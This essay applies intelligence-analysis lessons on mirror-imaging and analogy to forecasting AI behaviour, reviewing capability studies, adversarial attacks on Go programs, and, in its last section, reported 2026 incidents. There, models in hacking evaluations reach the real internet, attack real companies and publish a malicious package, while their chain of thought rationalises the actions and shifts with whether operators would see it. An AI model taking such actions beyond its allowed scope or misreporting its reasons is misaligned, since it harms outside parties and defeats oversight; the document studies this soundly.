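# Mirror-imaging and misleading analogies in anticipating how AI systems will behave

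## Mirror-imaging and reasoning by analogy in intelligence work

Forecasters make the error of mirror-imaging when they do not know some part of how another actor thinks and assume that it will behave as they would in its place. Intelligence agencies have worried about this for decades because their analysts must use incomplete evidence to predict what foreign governments will do. A related habit is reasoning by analogy, in which analysts infer the unknown features of a new situation from the known features of a familiar older one. Anyone trying to anticipate how an AI system will behave can fall into both habits, because the systems are new, the evidence about them is partial, and there is always something familiar to compare them with.

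Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, described mirror-imaging and reasoning by analogy for the CIA's own analysts. The book collects articles he wrote for internal use between 1978 and 1986 and relies on experiments in cognitive psychology. Analysts almost never have complete information, so their judgments go beyond the evidence. They tend to fill the gap with their own sense of what is reasonable, which is usually what is most readily available. Heuer treats a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" as a sign that an analyst is doing this.

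Heuer had in mind the recent case of India, which began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, US intelligence had no advance knowledge of them, even though the BJP, which had just won power, had openly committed itself to adding nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Heuer writes that analysts had assumed fear of American economic sanctions would hold the new government back. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the director of central intelligence, called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". He told reporters that officials had also read the BJP's platform like a Western one, as a set of promises that politicians quietly drop on taking office. Jeremiah blamed the mind-set only in part. India had hidden its preparations well, few people inside its government knew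 of them, and only one American analyst regularly covered the subject.

Heuer's other example is older and less well sourced. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that month that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. According to Heuer, many people in US intelligence dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no reason to want a nuclear weapon, since it had no enemy against which one would be useful. He adds that those who knew the country least were the most inclined to argue this way. His only stated source for the story is a conversation with Robert Jaster, a former national intelligence officer for southern Africa.

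In CIA's *Interagency Assessment* (1977), dated 18 August, analysts from several agencies concluded that South Africa would continue its nuclear weapons programme and eventually conduct a test. They reasoned mainly from what they knew of the Afrikaner leaders, who saw themselves as besieged, contemptuous of foreign opinion, and keen to show that outsiders could not push them around. The analysts thought threats would probably harden the government's resolve. Brzezinski (1977), Carter's national security adviser, passed the conclusion to the president four days later in *Information Items*. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, credits the agencies with having judged the programme correctly, since President F. W. de Klerk disclosed in 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s.

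So the South African case works better as an example of how to avoid a failure than as an example of one. In both 1977 and 1998, analysts had to judge whether the prospect of sanctions would stop a government from testing. In 1977 they asked how sanctions looked to Prime Minister Vorster and his cabinet, who had already begun to budget for a loss of Western credit. In 1998 they seem to have asked how sanctions would look to a sensible government, which in practice meant one like their own.

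### The September 1962 estimate on Cuba

The best-documented failure is the US forecast about Soviet missiles in Cuba, partly because the official in charge of it later defended it at length. Soviet shipments of military supplies to the island rose steeply in the summer of 1962. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), issued on 19 September, the US intelligence agencies judged that the buildup was mainly defensive and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to install missiles able to strike the United States.

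In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) described the evidence the agencies had. Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body responsible for such forecasts. His analysts could see that the deliveries were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences, but they had no report of a Soviet decision to send strategic missiles. Aerial photographs had shown no missile sites and had repeatedly disproved reports from observers on the ground. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reporting and found eight items that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them deserved real alarm, but none of those had reached Washington by 19 September.

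The analysts had no direct knowledge of how Soviet leaders weighed the risk, so they relied on precedent and on assumptions about how Moscow would reason. Because the Soviet leadership had moved cautiously through earlier Cold War crises, the analysts expected caution again. They also assumed that Moscow must know how furious Americans were about a communist government in Cuba, and that a leader who knew this would not take so large a gamble there. The agencies did consider missiles, and granted that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from them. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and that either would be inconsistent with everything the Soviets had done so far.

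On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. The crisis that followed lasted until 28 October, when the Soviet leadership agreed to remove the missiles.

The analysts were largely right about the Soviet aim, which they took to be protecting Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Michael Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reappraisal in the CIA's journal, accepts from historical research that this was Nikita Khrushchev's chief worry and that the strategic value of the missiles was apparently a secondary motive. The analysts went wrong in inferring the means from the aim. They reasoned that an offensive base might provoke the invasion the Soviets wanted to prevent, whereas Khrushchev calculated that missiles, once operational, would prevent it. Kent concedes that his analysts never followed that line of thought, although it extends their own premise.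 If weapons in Cuba deter an attack, more powerful weapons might deter it better.

Kent mostly defended his analysts. They missed the decision, he wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He held that one can predict a foreign leader fairly well if the leader is in his right mind, has to discuss the decision with advisers, understands his country's traditions and interests, and is well informed. Hundreds of estimates based on these assumptions had been right, he argued, and no method could predict a leader who departed violently from them. He also felt partly vindicated by the outcome, because the United States reacted to the missiles as strongly as his analysts had expected, which meant Khrushchev had misread the Americans.

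Critics who urged him to look at the world through Soviet eyes annoyed him, because he regarded this as the first rule of the trade and thought his experts had followed it. He was also unimpressed by theatrical ways of doing it. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The staff produced solutions to Soviet problems that fit Marxist doctrine perfectly, but no Soviet leader would have seriously considered them.

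Part of Kent's defence seems hard for modern critics to dismiss. A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, and Kent was right that an agency which always predicts the worst soon loses its readers. But his argument relies on calling Khrushchev's decision a "mistake", which judges it against an American understanding of how America would respond. The analysts did not know whether Khrushchev shared that understanding. Smith points out that the forecast depended on Moscow grasping how angry Americans were about Castro, and nothing in Kent's account suggests that anyone tested this assumption. In effect, the analysts treated Khrushchev as a Western rational actor.

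At least one person in Washington, the director of central intelligence John McCone, did reach the other conclusion. He told a National Security Council group on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he held to this view against the opposition of his own senior staff. One correct dissenter proves little, since somebody is usually on each side of an uncertain question, but his dissent does show that reaching this conclusion did not require hindsight.

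Kent's analysts knew a good deal about the Soviet Union, which makes the case more troubling. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a CIA veteran of some fifty years, explains how experts come to mirror-image anyway. They study a leader's speeches, biography and past decisions for years. This leaves fewer gaps in their knowledge, but they still fill those gaps with what would make sense to them, as people trained to reason in an American way.

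Davis's own example is the war of October 1973. CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilise, but believed that shrewd rulers do not start wars they will lose, and that Egypt needed several years to rebuild its air force. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles. As in Cuba, the analysts had identified a real obstacle but had not thought of how the other side might get round it.

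### Precedents and categories

The Cuban estimate rested on Soviet precedent as well as American common sense, and Heuer lists comparison with past cases among the main strategies analysts use to go beyond their evidence. An analyst judges a past situation comparable to the present one, then fills in what is unknown about the present with what is known about the past. Suppose an earlier crisis had features A, B and C and ended in war. The new crisis has A and B, so the analyst infers C and expects war. A theory could support the same inference, but it would draw on many cases rather than the one or few behind an analogy. The inference is sound only if the two situations share whatever produced the outcome. People tend not to check this, and assume that situations alike in some respects are alike in all.

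The problem is worse because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis observed in a line Heuer quotes, "historical analogies often precede, rather than follow, a careful analysis of a situation". A vivid precedent comes to mind at once, and the analyst then interprets the new situation mainly by its resemblance to the old one.

The historian Ernest May traced the effect through American foreign policy and found that policymakers were about a generation behind, trying to avoid the previous generation's mistake. In the 1930s they thought of 1914 and chose isolation, which might have kept the country out of the First World War but did nothing to prevent the Second. After 1945 they saw Soviet expansion as a repeat of Nazi expansion and chose containment, the policy that could have stopped Hitler. May complained that when policymakers look for an analogy, they "seize upon the first that comes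 to mind" and do not ask where it might mislead. A policy borrowed this way can still succeed, but nobody has checked whether it fits the new situation.

An analogy can give people the wrong answer to a question, but what Heuer calls "hardening of the categories" can keep them from asking it. People file memories under general headings. When they have no heading for something, they are unlikely to notice it, store it or recall it later. Heuer illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who gave people a brief look at playing cards with the colours swapped. People saw red spades as black because they had no ready place in memory for a red spade.

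The political equivalent was the category "international Communism", under which many Western observers grouped every communist country as part of one movement run from Moscow. When Yugoslavia under Tito broke with Stalin in 1948, many Americans downplayed the split. Western scholars were later slow to recognize the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, even after both governments had made it plain in their ideological statements. People who change their minds rarely go back and reassess what they have dismissed, and a report that seemed unimportant when it arrived does not become easier to remember once the analyst has a category for it.

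Heuer thinks people need such stored patterns and should not try to do without them. Chess masters who look at a board for five or ten seconds can reconstruct almost the whole position if it comes from a real game. If the pieces have been placed at random, they do no better than ordinary players, who remember the positions of about six pieces. Expertise consists mostly of recognising patterns. But governments and societies change, unlike the rules of chess, and an expert's patterns go out of date without warning.

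Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. Whenever reports of enemy preparations conflicted with the analysts' broad assumptions about the enemy, the analysts kept to their assumptions. But a study of failures could hardly have found anything very different. Most of the evidence on mirror-imaging has the same limit. The cases are famous because the forecasts failed, and nobody has counted the times when "they will do what we would do" turned out to be right. There may be many, given Kent's hundreds of successful estimates.

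This is perhaps why Heuer does not forbid mirror-imaging. He accepts that it "may be the only alternative" when an analyst cannot find out how the other side thinks, but he objects to putting much confidence in the result. He also accepts that analogy may be all an analyst has when data and theory are both missing, though he values it more as a source of hypotheses than of conclusions.

### From foreign governments to AI systems

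The AI systems that now raise these problems are mostly large language models. Such a model learns to continue text by training on enormous quantities of human writing, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text called the *chain of thought*. Several developers have also published a *safety framework*, a policy on which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Someone has to decide which hazards to assess before this testing can start.

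A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules that someone wrote down, so even a developer who has every number in the model cannot simply read off what it will do in an untried situation. People fill this gap with a template, a familiar case that stands in for the missing knowledge. The researcher Mark Bailey has explicitly applied the term mirror-imaging, which means using humans as the template, to AI. Two other templates also matter here.

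Expecting an AI system to behave like a person is the direct counterpart of mirror-imaging. A forecaster may assume that a model that handles a difficult task will manage an easier one, because a person would, or that its stated reasons for an action are the actual ones. Psychologists would call this an anthropomorphic bias, which means expecting something that is not human to have human-like abilities, motives or reasoning.

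People use earlier models to predict how a new one will behave, much as Kent's analysts used past Soviet conduct to predict what the Soviets would do. If the last few models did not behave in some way, people naturally expect that the next one will not either. This method often works, as it often did for Kent, but it does not show when it will fail.

Using other technologies as a template for AI raises May's problem. Someone who thinks of AI as another nuclear weapon, for example, carries over beliefs about who can build it, how it spreads and how governments might control it. Some of these beliefs may hold for AI and others may not, and we can't work out which from the comparison alone.

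Lessons from intelligence work apply imperfectly to AI. Kent and Khrushchev were both human, and they differed in culture, position and information, all of which an outsider can study, as the 1977 South Africa assessment did with the Afrikaner leadership. An AI model has no upbringing or national history to study in that sense, and it may not have a settled outlook at all. Even asking "what would I do in its place?" means less when it is unclear what its place is. This suggests that the human template could mislead more badly about a model than about a foreign leader. However, language models learn from human writing, so they may resemble people in ways that an arbitrary machine would not.

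Kent considered a leader predictable if he was of sound mind, consulted advisers, knew his country's traditions and was well informed, and Kent could usually count on these conditions. No one can take any of them for granted with an AI model. A model may act on a fragment of information about its own situation, and it does not have to persuade a cabinet first.

An AI system also need not be an adversary. India concealed its test preparations, and Sadat deceived Israel and the United States about what he needed for a war. A model can surprise people without any concealment, because nobody looked for the behavior. That changes both the explanation and the remedy, since much of intelligence work assumes an opponent who is trying to keep secrets.

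Developers have a large advantage over Kent because they can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Kent could not rerun the summer of 1962 with different American signals to see whether Khrushchev would still send the missiles. Heuer excused mirror-imaging on the grounds that the analyst has no other way to learn how the other side thinks. That excuse is weaker for AI wherever someone has thought of the right situation to test.

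## Judging what AI systems can do by what people can do

Developers can test only the situations they think of, and they often choose them by considering what a person would find hard. In people, related abilities usually occur together. Someone who can solve multivariable calculus problems can almost certainly do long division, so a teacher who has seen a student do the calculus does not bother to check the division. Likewise, someone who cannot divide is unlikely to manage calculus.

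An AI system's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, mention that ChatGPT passed an operations management course at the Wharton business school but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Anyone who knew only one of these results would have overestimated or underestimated ChatGPT's ability at the other task. Underestimating may be the worse mistake for someone assessing risks, because a model that fails easy puzzles could still be good at something harmful. Researchers often call this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

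### How people project human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people ordinarily judge each other. They assume that an agent has one level of ability in a field and that each task has one level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. Passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Most modern standardised tests use models like this to estimate students' proficiency.

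The trouble is that people know how hard a task is for humans but not how hard it is for the AI, so they use the one to estimate the other. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

where λ is 0 for someone who judges the AI entirely on its own terms and 1 for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

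To test this, they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average adult 67%. The adults' results varied by problem, from the easiest, which everyone solved, to the hardest, which 92% failed. ChatGPT missed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for the adults.

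Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 people to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected worse results on problems that humans find harder. Expected results fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person, but ChatGPT's actual results hardly fell at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

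In a smaller experiment, people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 rounds with feedback, some people still assumed that an AI that beats humans at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones, and chose it for everything. This was true of 34% of those who had dealt with an AI that had a name and a humanlike manner, and 15% of those to whom the researchers had presented the AI as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain.

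People made the opposite mistake in a field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to put the seat in the car and an answer about baby food are both useless, but the one about baby food looks much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey that other parents had rated equally useless. Among those who saw the stranger errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors made people less likely to choose a good tool.

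A more recent experiment counts against part of this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. But those who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only participants' stated expectations of AI shifted significantly with the difficulty of the failed tasks.

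Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unhumanlike tool if they can see where it fails. A calculator's inability to hold a conversation, for example, doesn't make people distrust it. The errors in their experiment were all at one end of the difficulty range, which made the pattern fairly easy to spot, whereas ChatGPT's errors on the school problems followed no pattern that a person could see. This difference might reconcile the two results. If so, people misjudge an AI mainly when they can't work out its own pattern of errors and have to rely on the human one.

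### When the better model gives worse results

Many tasks people give to language models have no benchmark, meaning no standard test with known answers. Users try a few questions, form an impression and decide what to hand over. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) built a theory of this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They write b(x|f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees how the model answered another question x′, the belief becomes b(x|x′,f), which they call the *human generalization function*. The difference between the two beliefs is what the person inferred about x from the answer to x′.

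They illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly but no others. Model 2 correctly answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question but gets single-variable calculus wrong. No person has Model 2's profile, because people learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus.

The user of Model 1 soon sees that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets 100% right answers. The user of Model 2 sees it succeed at arithmetic and at the harder kind of calculus, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. Model 2 gets two of the three kinds right, so 67% of its answers are correct. On a fixed exam with equal numbers of each kind, Model 2 would score 67% and Model 1 would score 33%.

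Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind. Model 1 gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two users come out even. If it does more harm, as it might in medicine, the user with the more capable model is worse off.

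Vafa and colleagues prove that if one of two imperfect models gets right everything the other does, there is always some pattern of human use under which the weaker model performs better. The proof does not establish whether people actually use models in such a way.

The researchers ran a survey that collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate or kept it. When the questions were paired at random, most people kept their estimate, which was reasonable because a right answer about a television sitcom is no evidence about arithmetic. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change people's estimates.

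People generalised in fairly regular ways. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of the two questions whether a respondent would revise. It scored 0.81 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer had been right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

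The last step was to compare these expectations with the performance of eight real models. The score for each model rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief after seeing the earlier answer, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. α is 1 for a user who hands over a question when at least 50% sure of a right answer, and 99 for a user who needs to be at least 99% sure.

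For the 50% user, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the small model Alpaca did worst at 0.466. For the 99% user, Alpaca came first at 0.392 and GPT-4 came last at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal appears in the data but is tiny. It is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, and on beliefs estimated by BERT rather than reported by people about those models. The similarity of the scores seems more informative. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers. The scores therefore imply that people's estimated confidence in wrong answers was a little over 60% for all eight models, so GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than Alpaca's, although it made far fewer of them.

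Some mistakes by the model Llama-2 70B show why people's abilities are an unreliable guide to what AI systems can do. The model correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording. Respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

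### Exams written for people

Developers and regulators rely more on benchmarks than on casual impressions, and many benchmarks reuse exams written for students. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject, but it works on people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error.

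Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A keystone rules out every way that people misunderstand the concept, but it may not rule out a misunderstanding that no person would have. An exam for people is therefore a valid test of a language model's understanding if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, which nobody has established. A model that passes the keystone without understanding the concept has "Potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend.

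In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the result rhymed, it correctly answered no.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for such failures on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that required them to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when asked to recognise examples. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it scales the figure so that random guessing would score 1.

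The researchers also asked each model to produce an example and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%. But o3-mini did no better than the other models in another test, in which the models wrote new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Those grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average.

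One objection is that people can also define a concept without being able to use it. Many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but fail to recognise a case of it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of model errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people, so their figures can't show that the gap between defining and using a concept is wider in models. They did try a stricter keystone test, which required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions, which partly answers the worry that models had just memorised the definitions.

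I would trust their argument about exams more than their percentages.

The argument holds whatever the exact failure rate, because an exam score predicts performance on other tasks only if the exam was designed to catch the errors that models make. The percentages are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares people with GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research. Given the same evidence, people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than chance. However, GPT-4o is well behind current models. The people's score may also be inflated because they answered after many of the advances had happened, though they were told to skip any they recognised.

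### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go is a cleaner case because nobody doubts that the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that a human player would anticipate. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

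Before each move, KataGo looks ahead by examining possible continuations, and the number it examines is counted in "visits". Without looking ahead, it lost all 1,000 games. At 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

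These results contradict the assumption that ability lies on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no ranking from weakest to strongest fits all three results.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. New ring attacks beat every version:

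| Repair | Attack's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Same repair, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same repair, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs partly worked. Defending against any one fixed attack took few resources, and some new attacks won less often when the defender looked further ahead. One of them won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program that had been through nine rounds, but only 4% at 4,096. The programs did not learn the general idea, however. A human who understands the danger of a ring can handle a bigger ring or one with different stones inside it, while the programs had to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which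 KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

Unlike a language model, KataGo learned by playing against itself, so there was less reason to expect humanlike mistakes from it. The attackers also had to search for the weakness deliberately, and they could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. For ordinary players, the belief that KataGo was strong everywhere worked well for years. It failed once somebody had a reason to look for an exception, as people who want to misuse an AI system do.

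### Whether better models have narrowed the gap

Better models narrow the gap between expected and actual performance because if a model gets nearly everything right, people who expect it to succeed will nearly always be right too. This is probably why GPT-4 did best in the survey by Vafa and colleagues when mistakes mattered little. But knowing that a model rarely fails does not help anyone predict where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good overall and still be difficult to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task in ways that users can't infer.

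AI systems' abilities remain uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks while scores on software benchmarks rise sharply. Most people would find the housework easier. But this is weak evidence of false expectations, since few people would infer from a program's skill at coding that a robot can load a dishwasher. People are more likely to be misled when a system fails at a task similar to one it does well, as with the two football puzzles.

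Asking a model whether it can do a task, as one might ask a colleague, is an unreliable way to find out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success. Most predicted which tasks they would pass better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

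Nearly all the direct evidence about expectations concerns lay people. The surveys by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux used models from around 2023, and Anthis and colleagues deliberately planted the errors in their tool. None measured what people expect of the models of late 2026, and the public may or may not have learned a good deal from daily use since those studies.

Professionals who are new to AI seem to make similar mistakes. In a 2023 field experiment that several of these papers cite, management consultants with access to GPT-4 did better on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked much the same. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a study in which radiologists given high-quality AI predictions did not become more accurate, because they weighted the predictions incorrectly. Both groups knew their own field well but still did not know where the AI was reliable.

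There is much less evidence about AI specialists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports forecasts that twelve of its coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, made before the experiments. They knew in detail how the AI agent was set up but not which research questions it would get. They estimated the chance that it would write a paper that the people who did the original research would accept. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. Seven expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one expected it to come from poor execution.

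The agents did all the engineering on both research questions, and the original authors rejected both papers. That fits the majority's view of where the agents were weak. Two trials are far too few to show whose probability was right, but twelve specialists with the same information gave answers from under 10% to 95%, so some of them must have been badly wrong about what the agent could do.

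## Reading an AI system's stated reasons as a person's

Models are poor at predicting their own success, but investigators who want to know why a model did something still rely heavily on what it writes. A chain of thought often reads like a person thinking aloud, and readers tend to treat it that way.

Suppose a man walks off with someone else's coat and says he thought it was his own. We usually accept that as the reason, and we assume he would have left the coat if he had known whose it was. If he says taking other people's coats is wrong, we expect him not to take them. Both inferences can fail, because people make excuses and break their own rules, but they work often enough that courts and employers depend on them.

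Researchers can test whether a false belief caused a model's action and whether a model's judgement that something is harmful restrains it. If the belief caused the action, correcting the belief should prevent the action. If the judgement restrains the model, the model should attack less often when its output states that an attack would hurt someone. Two sets of security incidents in 2026 gave researchers a reason to run these tests.

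### Anthropic's first explanation

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar.

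Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models with access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed.

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

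Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Its evidence for the belief was what the models had written. Mythos 5, for example, noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its arguments was that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. A person would not find the current date suspicious, but a model's sense of the date comes from training text that ends some time before anyone uses the model.

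The July post criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what the model believed, and said a human participant would probably have realised from them that this was no longer just an evaluation. But it still accepted Mythos 5's account of its own belief. It also treated it as somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped, while warning that three incidents were too few to show a trend.

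On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the explanation. By then it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had studied the first three in detail. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Calling Anthropic's mistake mirror-imaging is an interpretation; the company itself blames its hurry to disclose the incidents. But like Kent's analysts in 1962, it could not see the reasons behind the actions, and it assumed the reason that would have explained them in a person. That explanation was also comfortable for a developer, because it put most of the fault in the test set-up.

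### Testing whether the belief caused the attack

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth. Anthropic's researchers showed the output of each action to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding record, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies took 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. The original chain of thought clearly did so only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

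The 79% and the 1% do not measure quite the same thing, because the fresh copies answered a question that nobody asked Mythos 5 during the incident. This matters less than it might seem, since counting only the outputs in which Mythos 5 took a view raises the 1% only to about 1.5%.

A more serious problem is that the original run was told at the start that there was no internet access, while the fresh copies saw the outputs without being told this. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind, so ordinary trust in a false briefing could explain part of the gap.

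However, Mythos 5's answers changed during the run even though the briefing stayed the same. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in as many as 88% of its answers. That figure fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when Mythos 5 published the package, although it had seen much more of the real internet by then.

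The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in the ordinary version of the question and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

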